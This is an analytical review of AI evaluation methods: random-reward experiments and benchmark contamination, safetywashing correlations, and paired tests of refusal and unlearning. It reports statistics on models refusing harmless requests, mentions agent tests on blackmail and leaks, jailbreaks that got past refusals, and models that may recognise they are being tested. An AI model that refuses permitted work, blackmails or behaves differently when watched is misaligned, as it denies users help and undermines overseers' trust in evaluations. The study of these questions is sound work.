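Wu and colleagues suspected test-set contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, more than the 49.4% it scored on complete ones in the other study's set-up. On LiveMathBench, a test published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither model completed any problem from 60% of its text. This negative control makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation for the MATH-500 result.

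This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show that random rewards raise the score by making the model reproduce memorised answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The problems take between 1 and 20 steps and have answers such as 8586.00036544592. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with a given number of steps and tested it on 300 others.

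The model rarely gets such an answer exactly right, so a reward of 0 or 1 would have taught it almost nothing. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward for the "correct" condition instead. For an output *a* and a true answer *b*, it is

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *ε*), 1),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward falls with both the absolute and the relative error. With it, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, and these gains faded on 10-step problems. When they rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

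Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems explain the gains on MATH-500, but their arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Writing code helps set up a word problem, but it helps less when the difficulty is computing long decimals without a calculator. The clipping account also predicts little gain on the arithmetic problems, because the right tokens are not especially likely to begin with. Wu and colleagues give 0.5 as a typical probability in the 10-step problems. New competition problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better match. The closest available evidence comes from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage,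 and the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits contamination, but with 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the problem and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen was learning to go straight from a familiar problem to a stored answer, and that this made it somewhat worse at modelling text in general.

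They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see where this restored the correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and abruptly stopped working at layer 21, so they place the trigger for recall in layers 18 to 20. Copying activations had little effect in Llama. Scaling certain neurons in the relevant layers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on leaked benchmarks.

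These interventions show that the layers contribute to the gain, but not that they hold memorised answers. Yan and colleagues classified a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a newly strengthened coding habit would produce the same change. Llama is not a sufficient control, since it lacks both the memorised problems and the coding habit. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had, so they too attribute some of the gain to causes other than memory.

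### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation, that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. A random reward does harm when it reinforces a wrong answer, and a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers. This would explain why Qwen suffers less than Llama, but not why Qwen improves, since avoiding damage doesn't make a model better. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly attributes the conflicting results to how well each model already fits the task.

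Wu and colleagues reject model strength as the explanation because Qwen, although better at mathematics than Llama, gained nothing reliable from random rewards on the new arithmetic. This is evidence against general mathematical strength, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who think the relevant strength is accuracy on the training questions, because Qwen almost never got the long calculations exactly right.

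Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran a more direct test with two saved versions of the same OLMo model. One came from the end of general pre-training and the other from early in mid-training, the next stage, which uses more selective and task-focused data. Each version answered newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets of answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. If the damage depends only on how many wrong answers happen to earn a reward, training on the same set should affect both versions similarly.

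| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Score before | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more from either set of answers, so something about the model besides the quality of its answers must matter. But when it learned from the pre-training version's answers, most of the gain came from one run, which reached 80.0% and accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained in total. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points, no more than the pre-training version did. The comparison on the mid-training version's answers is more reliable, because the best run there accounts for only about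 a fifth of the total gain.

### Random rewards as a probe

These gains also count against contamination as a complete explanation, because no model could have memorised problems that Mao and colleagues generated themselves. They suggest using random rewards to find out what a model could do with more training. An ordinary training experiment can't separate abilities the model already had from those it learned from the answer key. A model can't learn which answers are right from random rewards, so any gain must come from the model, the text of the questions and the training algorithm.

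They found that the effects of correct and random rewards changed over three stages of the OLMo model's development. Early in pre-training, neither helped much. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, with four of eight runs ending between 59.0% and 77.5%.

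This last stage gives inconsistent results. Across the twelve mid-training versions that Mao and colleagues tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. They often report the best of several runs, but choosing that run requires the correct answers that the method is supposed to withhold, so the average gain is a safer measure.

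In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the result on a marked line. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned any arithmetic from meaningless problems, so the successful runs must have reinforced a way of responding that the instruction brings out. They accept that this may only be a better way of producing answers the model could already reach.

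No single explanation covers all of these results. Memorised problems probably inflate Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but they can't explain gains on new problems. A bias towards existing habits is consistent with both, because a memorised answer is one kind of habit. It is still unclear whether clipping is the main source of that bias.

### Why the difference is not the gain in reasoning

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 when trained with random ones. The 7.7-point difference would measure the improvement in reasoning only if random rewards were a perfect placebo whose effect simply adds to that of correct feedback, and there is evidence against this.

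The model wrote more and more code when trained with random rewards. When it was trained with correct rewards, its use of code rose at first, then fell as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This reasoning partly replaced the coding habit that produced the gain under random rewards. Subtracting that full gain from the gain under correct rewards therefore removes the effect of a habit that the model trained with correct rewards relies on less.

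The ceiling on scores also affects this comparison. The model initially failed 50.6% of the problems. Training with random rewards reduced that by 21.4 points, and training with correct rewards reduced it by 29.1. If correct feedback and whatever produces the gain under random rewards fix problems independently, correct feedback alone would have raised the score by about 13 points, more than the 7.7-point difference between the two gains.

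The result also depends on when the experimenter stops training. At step 150, the model scored 78.2% with correct rewards and 65.0% with random ones, a difference of 13.2 points. By step 300, the random-reward run had narrowed the gap by several points. Mao and colleagues' runs differed widely, so a single random-reward run is a poor basis for any estimate.

A prompt that lowers the model's starting score inflates the measured gains from both random and correct rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each problem in the official chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, than when they gave it the bare problem. Much of the gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than Qwen's default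 prompt, nearly as much as random rewards gained. A low starting score doesn't change the difference between the two gains, but it does change their ratio. Measured from the default prompt's score, random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct ones. Measured from the 64.4% that the model scored when it had to begin its answers with Python, they achieve 6.4 of 14.1 points, or 45%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reasonably argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

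The remaining 7.7 points may not reflect better reasoning either. Correct rewards can strengthen recall of correct answers more selectively than random rewards, and they teach the answer format that the checker accepts. On a leaked benchmark, both effects would contribute to the difference.

A small difference doesn't show that correct feedback matters little, either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the maths model, rose from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500 with correct rewards. When the experimenters inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, it still reached 72.02%, but at 50% it didn't learn. Learning therefore depended on the reward signal, even though a weak signal worked almost as well as a perfect one.

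### The same practice for older and newer models

Random-reward experiments vary the feedback and keep the practice constant. In comparisons between published models, the amount of practice usually varies too, because each developer decides how much its model practises tasks like those in popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice exams or worked arithmetic problems to the training data because such tasks are useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, and it isn't test-set contamination because it doesn't involve the test questions.

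Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared more than fifty base models on MMLU and GSM8K, dividing them into those trained before and after November 2023. Among models trained with similar amounts of computation, the newer ones scored clearly higher. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked word problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The older models improved more, and the newer ones no longer had a statistically significant lead.

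Unlike a placebo, this treatment gives models real practice. Nobody can remove the practice a finished model has already had, so the experimenters gave every model enough additional practice to make the earlier differences unimportant. A model that had already practised a lot should gain little, and one that had barely practised should catch up.

The result could also mean that fine-tuning taught the older models mathematics or facts that newer models had learned in other ways. For MMLU, a further comparison makes practice with the format a better explanation. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when scoring was based on the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer, but they led when the same questions appeared as lettered options in the style of MMLU. Both versions required the same knowledge. This argument doesn't extend to GSM8K, where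 practice consists of solving problems, so familiarity with the task is hard to separate from skill at arithmetic.

One can object that practice is itself a source of capability. People who have solved thousands of algebra problems are better at algebra, and we don't adjust their exam scores for the practice. For a customer who wants to use a model as it comes, on a task that resembles the benchmark, the unadjusted score is the right one, however the model learned to answer multiple-choice questions. The adjustment matters for broader claims, such as the claim that newer models reason better in general or that a new design learns more from the same amount of computation. A lead that disappears after a modest amount of practice on one task is weak evidence for an advantage on tasks that neither group has practised.

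Equal practice can also hide a real difference between models. If better general training has made one model good at arithmetic, and fine-tuning makes another equally good, their scores will match even though only the second needed the fine-tuning. The lack of a statistically significant lead also doesn't prove that the models are equal.

In other cases, giving models the same practice reveals a difference that their original scores did not show. Mao and colleagues found two versions of the OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic word problems. After identical training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. The sudden jumps gradually disappeared as the models practised the task. Smaller models had apparently scored at chance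 level partly because they had never learned how to do the test.

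## Correlations between safety scores and general capability

Training experiments are expensive, and most developers don't publish enough for anyone else to repeat their training, but correlations require only the scores of many finished models. If the models that do well on a safety test are mostly the ones that do well on everything else, the test may lack discriminant validity. A developer could then raise its models' scores on the test just by training a bigger model, and present the gain as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and was the first large study of which benchmarks allow it.

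### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and their scores on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They analysed 27 base models separately. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more because its scores were more spread out. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, the model's capability score is

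*C*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>i12</sub>.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights that make *C* vary most between models, subject to their squares adding up to 1. *C* alone captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'.

Those percentages show little more than that the benchmarks correlate. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675 for the chat models. If 12 tests all correlate with one another at 0.675, the first principal component captures (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 of the variance, or 70%, whatever the reason for the correlations.

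Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. The table shows results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 0.82 |
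| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

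"Safetywashing" classes a correlation below 0.40 between safety scores and general capability as low. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. The paper concludes that around half of safety benchmarks inadvertently measure general capability.

That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated with general capability at 0.78. It is on the list, like QuALITY, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Such studies test whether the supervision works, so the model's own accuracy was never a very plausible measure of safety. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are better examples of the problem, because people cite their scores as evidence of moral understanding or honesty.

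The WMDP correlation is about as strong as QuALITY's, but it is negative because models score better when they know less of the tested material. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unsuitable for safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores. A developer could still get a better score with a weaker model, so the score is hard to interpret without checking what else the model can't do.

### Calibration and other matched comparisons

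Some of the results have a built-in control. AdvGLUE takes a language test called GLUE and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to fool a model. AdvGLUE scores correlated with capability at 0.66, and scores on the corresponding unaltered questions correlated at 0.62, so the attacks did not separate robustness from general language skill. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that leaves out the information needed to answer and another that supplies it. The correlation was −0.37 for the first set and 0.77 for the second, which mostly tests reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has nevertheless reported the second set as a safety metric.

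The way a test is scored can matter just as much. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that is right in a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *c*, it splits into

average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

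Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09, while one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time gets a worse score, 0 + 0.24, despite being just as well calibrated. Across chat models, better Brier scores on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.955. When Ren and colleagues used only the square root of the first term, the correlation dropped to 0.20. The second term depends on accuracy, so the argument that capability affects the score doesn't rest on correlation alone.

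*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* recommends that the makers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and look for safety properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable. It says developers should claim progress in safety only when the improvement is larger than their gains in capability would produce. It also recommends rechecking old benchmarks as training methods change.

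A low correlation with general capability does not prove that a safety benchmark is good, as they acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. A new benchmark should also agree with other tests of the same safety property (convergent validity).

### Factor models and model size

Factor analysis is a close relative of PCA that allows for measurement error. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes how it carries over from psychology, with models in place of the people who take a test and tasks in place of the questions. In the usual notation,

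*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is a model's list of test scores, *f* is its level on a few hidden factors, *L* is a table of loadings that measure how strongly each factor affects each test, and *e* is anything peculiar to one test, such as an odd answer format. PCA has no *e* term, so these peculiarities end up in the capability score. If there is only one factor and all variables have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

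One factor describes scores on ordinary capability benchmarks quite well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, connects this pattern to *g*, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for human intelligence. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A second component in its data was only borderline significant. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tentatively interprets this component as strength at agentic tasks combined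 with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics.

It is less clear what the general factor consists of. Kearns claims that such factors are often proxies for model size, based on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. Ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. This factor was moderately related to the number of parameters (*R*² = 0.47). Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is most strongly associated with simple counting and parsing, the second with tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of many steps.

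Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single factor. But the new model also replaced the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, which lets scores flatten out near the guessing level and near 100%. With the curve but without size, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve accounts for nearly all of the change. Including size still improved the fit by two statistical criteria that penalise complexity. The new model also had a lower average error than a PCA-based method when predicting results on left-out subtasks, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64).

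When Kearns subtracted the score that size predicts for each model, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size thus explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the remainder may still be scale, because a parameter count doesn't include how much data a model was trained on. The study included no safety tests, so it doesn't show whether safety forms a factor of its own.

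### Removing capability from a correlation

Suppose two safety tests, *X* and *Y*, correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with general capability, *G*. If capability were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation measures what they share beyond that. It is the correlation between the two scores after subtracting from each the part that a straight line on capability predicts:

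*r*<sub>XY·G</sub> = (*r*<sub>XY</sub> − *r*<sub>XG</sub>*r*<sub>YG</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>XG</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>YG</sub>²)] = (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

Capability doesn't predict 36% of the variance in each test's scores. The correlation of 0.7 between the tests is only slightly higher than capability alone would produce, so it is weak evidence that they measure the same safety property. Each test could still measure a different safety property in the remaining 36%, but that variance could also be noise.

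The partial correlation is also uncertain. If these correlations came from 26 independent models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.53. Correcting for measurement error would lower it to about −0.04 if a tenth of the variance in the capability score is noise, or raise it to about 0.38 if instead a fifth of the variance in each safety score is noise.

By the same algebra, two tests that both correlate at 0.8 with capability must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more (0.64 − 0.36). So if two safety tests rank the same models in unrelated orders, they can't both be close proxies for capability.

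### Newer studies of safety scores

Many safety benchmarks disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 56 benchmarks. Rankings correlated consistently across benchmarks labelled with the same capability, but not across those labelled with the same safety concept. A concept such as harmlessness may have several parts, so the paper doesn't treat the disagreement as a sign of bad construction. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for such parts in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests, and TruthfulQA belonged to another that was almost unrelated to strictness (0.01).

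*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied partial correlations to tests of agents, controlling for capability with MMLU and GPQA, one of which Ren and colleagues had listed as a safety test. After this adjustment, AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports the claim that they measure that narrow property but is only weak evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can score as safer because it is less competent.

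Wang and colleagues found no such link for the other two benchmarks that most of the models had completed. One tests how well models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, and the other tests how well they resist malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. After adjustment, their correlations with jailbreak resistance were between −0.20 and 0.21. With about 20 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

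Capability had no consistent relationship with safety in these data. It correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, at 0.08 with jailbreak resistance and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, likewise reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. It concludes that capability and safety are largely unrelated. LMArena is an imperfect measure of capability, though. Ren and colleagues classed it, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark and found that it correlated at 0.62 with their capability score.

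### The choice of models

The correlation between two scores depends on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and recognising harmless behaviour across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when they expanded that comparison from 21 models to 40.

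The range of models matters even in large samples. Ren and colleagues' chat models ran from one with half a billion parameters to some with more than a hundred billion. Such models differ on almost any task, so most tests will rank them similarly. Epoch AI gives the same explanation for some of the high correlations between benchmarks whose results span many years. A narrow range has the opposite effect. Suppose a test correlates at 0.8 with capability, and a researcher keeps only models whose capability varies half as much. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation falls to

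(0.8 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.25) ≈ 0.55.

If the models' spread in capability is a quarter of the original, the correlation falls to 0.32, even though the test and what it measures haven't changed. Ren and colleagues would call that low. A benchmark's maker could therefore meet their recommendation of a low correlation by reporting one from models of similar capability.

The correlation also depends on the kind of model. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Base models have had little or no training in refusing, so a more capable one is probably just better at doing what the prompt asks. Chat models also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse, which weakens the correlation.

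Models aren't independent samples either. Eight of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and they share much of their training. Even with 26 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.7. With related models, the interval would be wider.

One remedy is to compare models from the same developer, as Wang and colleagues did in the expanded sample for the six developers with at least four models each. The correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks. After adjusting for capability, they found sizeable differences in safety between developers. These differences would be hard to explain if the tests measured only capability, although MMLU and GPQA may miss some of the skills that agents need.

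### When safety depends on capability

A safety property may require capability. A medical model can't warn a patient about a dangerous drug combination unless it knows the combination is dangerous, so better-informed models would score higher on a valid test of such warnings. Controlling for capability would then remove part of the safety property from the scores, and a small partial correlation would make a good test look worthless.

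The correlation could also arise if developers with larger budgets spend more on both general training and safety training. Their models would then be more capable and safer, even if neither kind of training affected the other property. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is the explanation or the safety test is actually measuring capability. Ren and colleagues therefore infer too much when they take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures capability. But the inference is sound for the Brier score, where the formula shows how accuracy affects it, and reasonable for AdvGLUE, where they had the unaltered questions for comparison.

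Their advice about research priorities still holds despite this objection. If a property improves with capability for whatever reason, it will probably keep improving as developers build stronger models, and safety researchers may do more good working on other problems. This reasoning applies only while the trend continues, and even then the property may not improve enough, or soon enough for the models people already use.

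### The effect of one training method

A correlation across models doesn't show why a training method raised one model's score. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to admit uncertainty, and its TruthfulQA score rises by 10 points while its results on all 12 capability benchmarks stay the same. A general gain in capability probably didn't cause the rise, even though TruthfulQA correlates with capability at 0.81 across models. But the model may have learned the test's format, or learned to avoid committing itself, which can raise the score because "I have no comment" counts as truthful when models write their own answers to TruthfulQA.

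Capability can affect a safety benchmark's scores even when the two are uncorrelated across models. The correlation may be absent because some developers train their models to refuse a great deal and others don't. A method that makes one model better at understanding requests could still raise that model's score. To find the cause of an improvement, a researcher needs the model's safety and capability scores before and after training, preferably alongside those of a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training.

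Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they don't trust the field to keep to such comparisons. They cite research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures. Early work used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers drifted back to measures that correlated more strongly with capability.

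## Paired tests of refusal and of knowledge removal

Some evaluations test a model both on what it should no longer do and on something similar that it should still do. Without the second test, a model can look safer because it refuses more of everything or because it has become less capable. Similarly, a toxic chemical can look like a receptor blocker in a light-based cell assay because dying cells give off less light.

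A low harmfulness score can result from refusal or from inability. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) puts refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale, and Claude scored low partly because it refused more often than the other models. *LJ-Bench* (2026) examined whether Gemma-2B, a small model, scored low because it refused or because it couldn't write a detailed answer. Most of its responses received the lowest score, which the study treats as refusal. When an attack got past the refusals, the model could produce detailed instructions, so inability was probably not the main reason for its low scores.

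### Harmless requests that look harmful

A test for indiscriminate refusal needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program is probably reacting to the word "kill". XSTest pairs such requests with similarly worded harmful ones, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 harmless prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share of responses with either refusal label.

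Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 5%. Model A scores higher on a test with only harmful requests. But the gap between the two refusal rates is 38 points for A and 90 for B. A model that refused at random would have a gap of zero, however often it refused.

A could still be the better choice if the harm is severe enough. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A answers 20 of these and B answers 50. A also refuses 59,400 of the 99,000 harmless requests, while B refuses 4,950. Choosing A therefore prevents 30 harmful answers but adds 54,450 refusals of harmless requests, or 1,815 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be worth it for requests about pandemic viruses, but hardly for requests about shoplifting.

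Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate caution from the ability to tell two things apart, allows a further comparison. Assume that each model places requests on a scale of apparent danger and refuses those above a threshold. If the harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width on that scale, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

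where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. This gives 1.80 for A and 3.29 for B. If B's developer made it cautious enough to refuse 98% of harmful requests, it would refuse about 11% of harmless ones, far fewer than A's 60%. On these assumptions, A is not just more cautious than B but also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

However, a pair of refusal rates can't show whether a model has lost its abilities. A model that answered every harmless request with nonsense would have an over-refusal rate of zero, so testers also have to score the quality of the answers.

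### Refusal in recent models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on prompts from ten collections. The classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so they could show little difference between models. Some requests never get an answer because a separate classifier run by the provider blocks them. Jordan recorded these blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Users experience both as refusals, but retraining the model wouldn't remove the blocks. Chance also affects the results. Jordan gave each model four more attempts at the prompts it had refused, leaving out clearly harmful ones. Every model refused some of these prompts on one attempt but not on another, and the number of such prompts ranged from 9 to 144 per model.

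*RefusalBench* (2026) uses three tiers of prompts about biological research, including a benign tier and a borderline tier. Each model in the table refused the most prompts in the third tier.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Third tier | Third tier minus benign, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
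| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0 |

Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% of all prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%. Both models refused every prompt in the third tier, so the whole increase came from benign and borderline prompts. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%), which is hard to explain as a sensible response to risk. *RefusalBench* traces this to four subfields that involve design work.

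The rates also depend on what counts as refusal. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of responses across all models and prompts, or 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond are included. A single rule for counting partial answers can mislead, because a partial answer gives some help with a harmless question and may contain the dangerous part of the answer to a harmful one.

Developers also publish paired results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports tests of harmful and harmless requests covering the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model), 96.65% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.59% of harmless requests. With the claude.ai system prompt, the figures were 99.20% and 1.54%. The system prompt therefore cut harmful responses by about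 three quarters and made refusals of harmless requests 2.6 times as frequent.

If the system prompt had only made the model more cautious, the bell-curve calculation would predict 98.6% harmless responses at that level of over-refusal. The actual figure is higher, so the system prompt may also have helped the model tell harmful requests from benign ones. This evidence is weak because the calculation depends on the far tails of the assumed curves, and because Anthropic also counts safe redirection as a harmless response. On child safety, over-refusal rose from 0.63% to 1.35% with the system prompt, but the share of harmless responses stayed at about 99.9%, which left little room for improvement.

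An average over 16 policy areas can hide a problem in one of them. Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, and the increase was largest for questions about explosives, where it was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulation. As a coding agent on cybersecurity tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The paired tests leave out the safeguards added in the finished products, so they don't count harmless requests that a separate classifier would block. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests could also change if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

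### WMDP and MMLU

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, where an attacker may still reach it. Knowledge removal, or "unlearning", is training meant to delete one body of knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the most widely used tests of unlearning. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its first version had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Because publishing dangerous facts would help attackers, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them.

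Li and colleagues consider a low-scoring model unlikely to have the knowledge an attacker needs. But a damaged model would also score low, so they tested each model on MMLU too. MMLU is a negative control because deleting weapons knowledge should not affect a model's answers to most of its questions.

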